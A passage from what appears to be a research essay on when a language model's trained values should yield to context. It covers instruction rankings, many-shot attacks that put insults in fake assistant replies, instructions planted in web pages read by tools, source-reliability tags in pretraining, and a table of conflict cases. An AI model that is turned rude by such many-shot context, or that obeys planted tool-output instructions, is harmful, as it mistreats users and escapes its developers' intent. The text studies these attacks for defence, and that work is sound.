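The ranking doesn't quite fit many-shot attacks. It leaves out the assistant's own earlier replies, where the plain version of the attack puts its insults. It also settles conflicts between instructions, and the insulting prompt contains no such conflict. To cover these attacks, the training data would have to include fake assistant replies that the model should not take as a guide to its own behaviour. Some trained values also have to rank above the system prompt, because a model that always obeys it would cause harm if the prompt's writer told it to.

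A source's authority over the model's behaviour is also different from its reliability about facts. Tool output comes last in the ranking because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page, but a tool often has the best information. Shapira and colleagues found that models gave particular weight to claims presented as the result of a lookup. A web page should be able to change the model's view of who won an election, but not make it insult the reader. To learn this, a model needs documents that contain both useful facts and instructions it should ignore.

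A model might learn some of this in pretraining if documents carried consistent marks of their source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a Pythia model on statements marked with one of two random tags, the first for statements that agreed with the rest of the data and the second for statements that contradicted it. In later fine-tuning, the model learned more from new statements with the first tag. The effect was small and concerned what the model stored in its weights. No one has tested whether source marks in pretraining would also change how much a model relies on text in its prompt.

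### Values that should adapt

Context should be able to override some trained values. Dierking and colleagues studied questions on which reasonable people differ, such as how to balance personal freedom against loyalty to a group. As training towards one side continued, the models increasingly failed to take the other side, even when the prompt explicitly told them to. This would be a loss for a user from a culture with different customs, but it is also direct evidence that training on a value can weaken the context's influence over it.

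In most of the failures, though, the models could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the other view, so they had not simply become firmer. A model that couldn't recognise rudeness would be useless to a forum moderator. Dierking and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 only to recognise which answer matched which view. Its ability to follow either view on request rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its trained preference when the prompt didn't specify a view. The two tasks had similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between them. Developers want a model to have a default for local customs and be able to depart from it, but the same training also carries a risk for politeness, because teaching a model to recognise rudeness could make a rude character easier to bring out.

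The table suggests how a developer might sort some common conflicts.

| Conflict | What should usually win | What the training data should show |
|---|---|---|
| A recent document contradicts a remembered fact | Context | Facts that change, with dated sources |
| A user contradicts a well-known fact without evidence | Training | People who keep a correct answer until they see evidence |
| A company asks for blunt feedback | Context | Blunt speakers who still respect the listener |
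| A user follows different customs of address | Context | Courtesy in many local forms |
| The prompt contains hundreds of unexplained insults | Training | Speakers who become polite again |
| A novelist asks for a rude character's next line | Context, within the story | Authors who write rude dialogue but are polite themselves |

Politeness appears in several of these rows because its form depends on custom while its purpose doesn't. First names are friendly in one office and disrespectful in another, but demeaning someone is rude in both. A corpus that showed only one style of courtesy might make that style hard to change, so the examples should vary. In the experiments with handwritten characters, however, more variation within a class made the model rely more on its context. If manners work the same way, teaching politeness in many forms could make it more adaptable but also easier to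 override.
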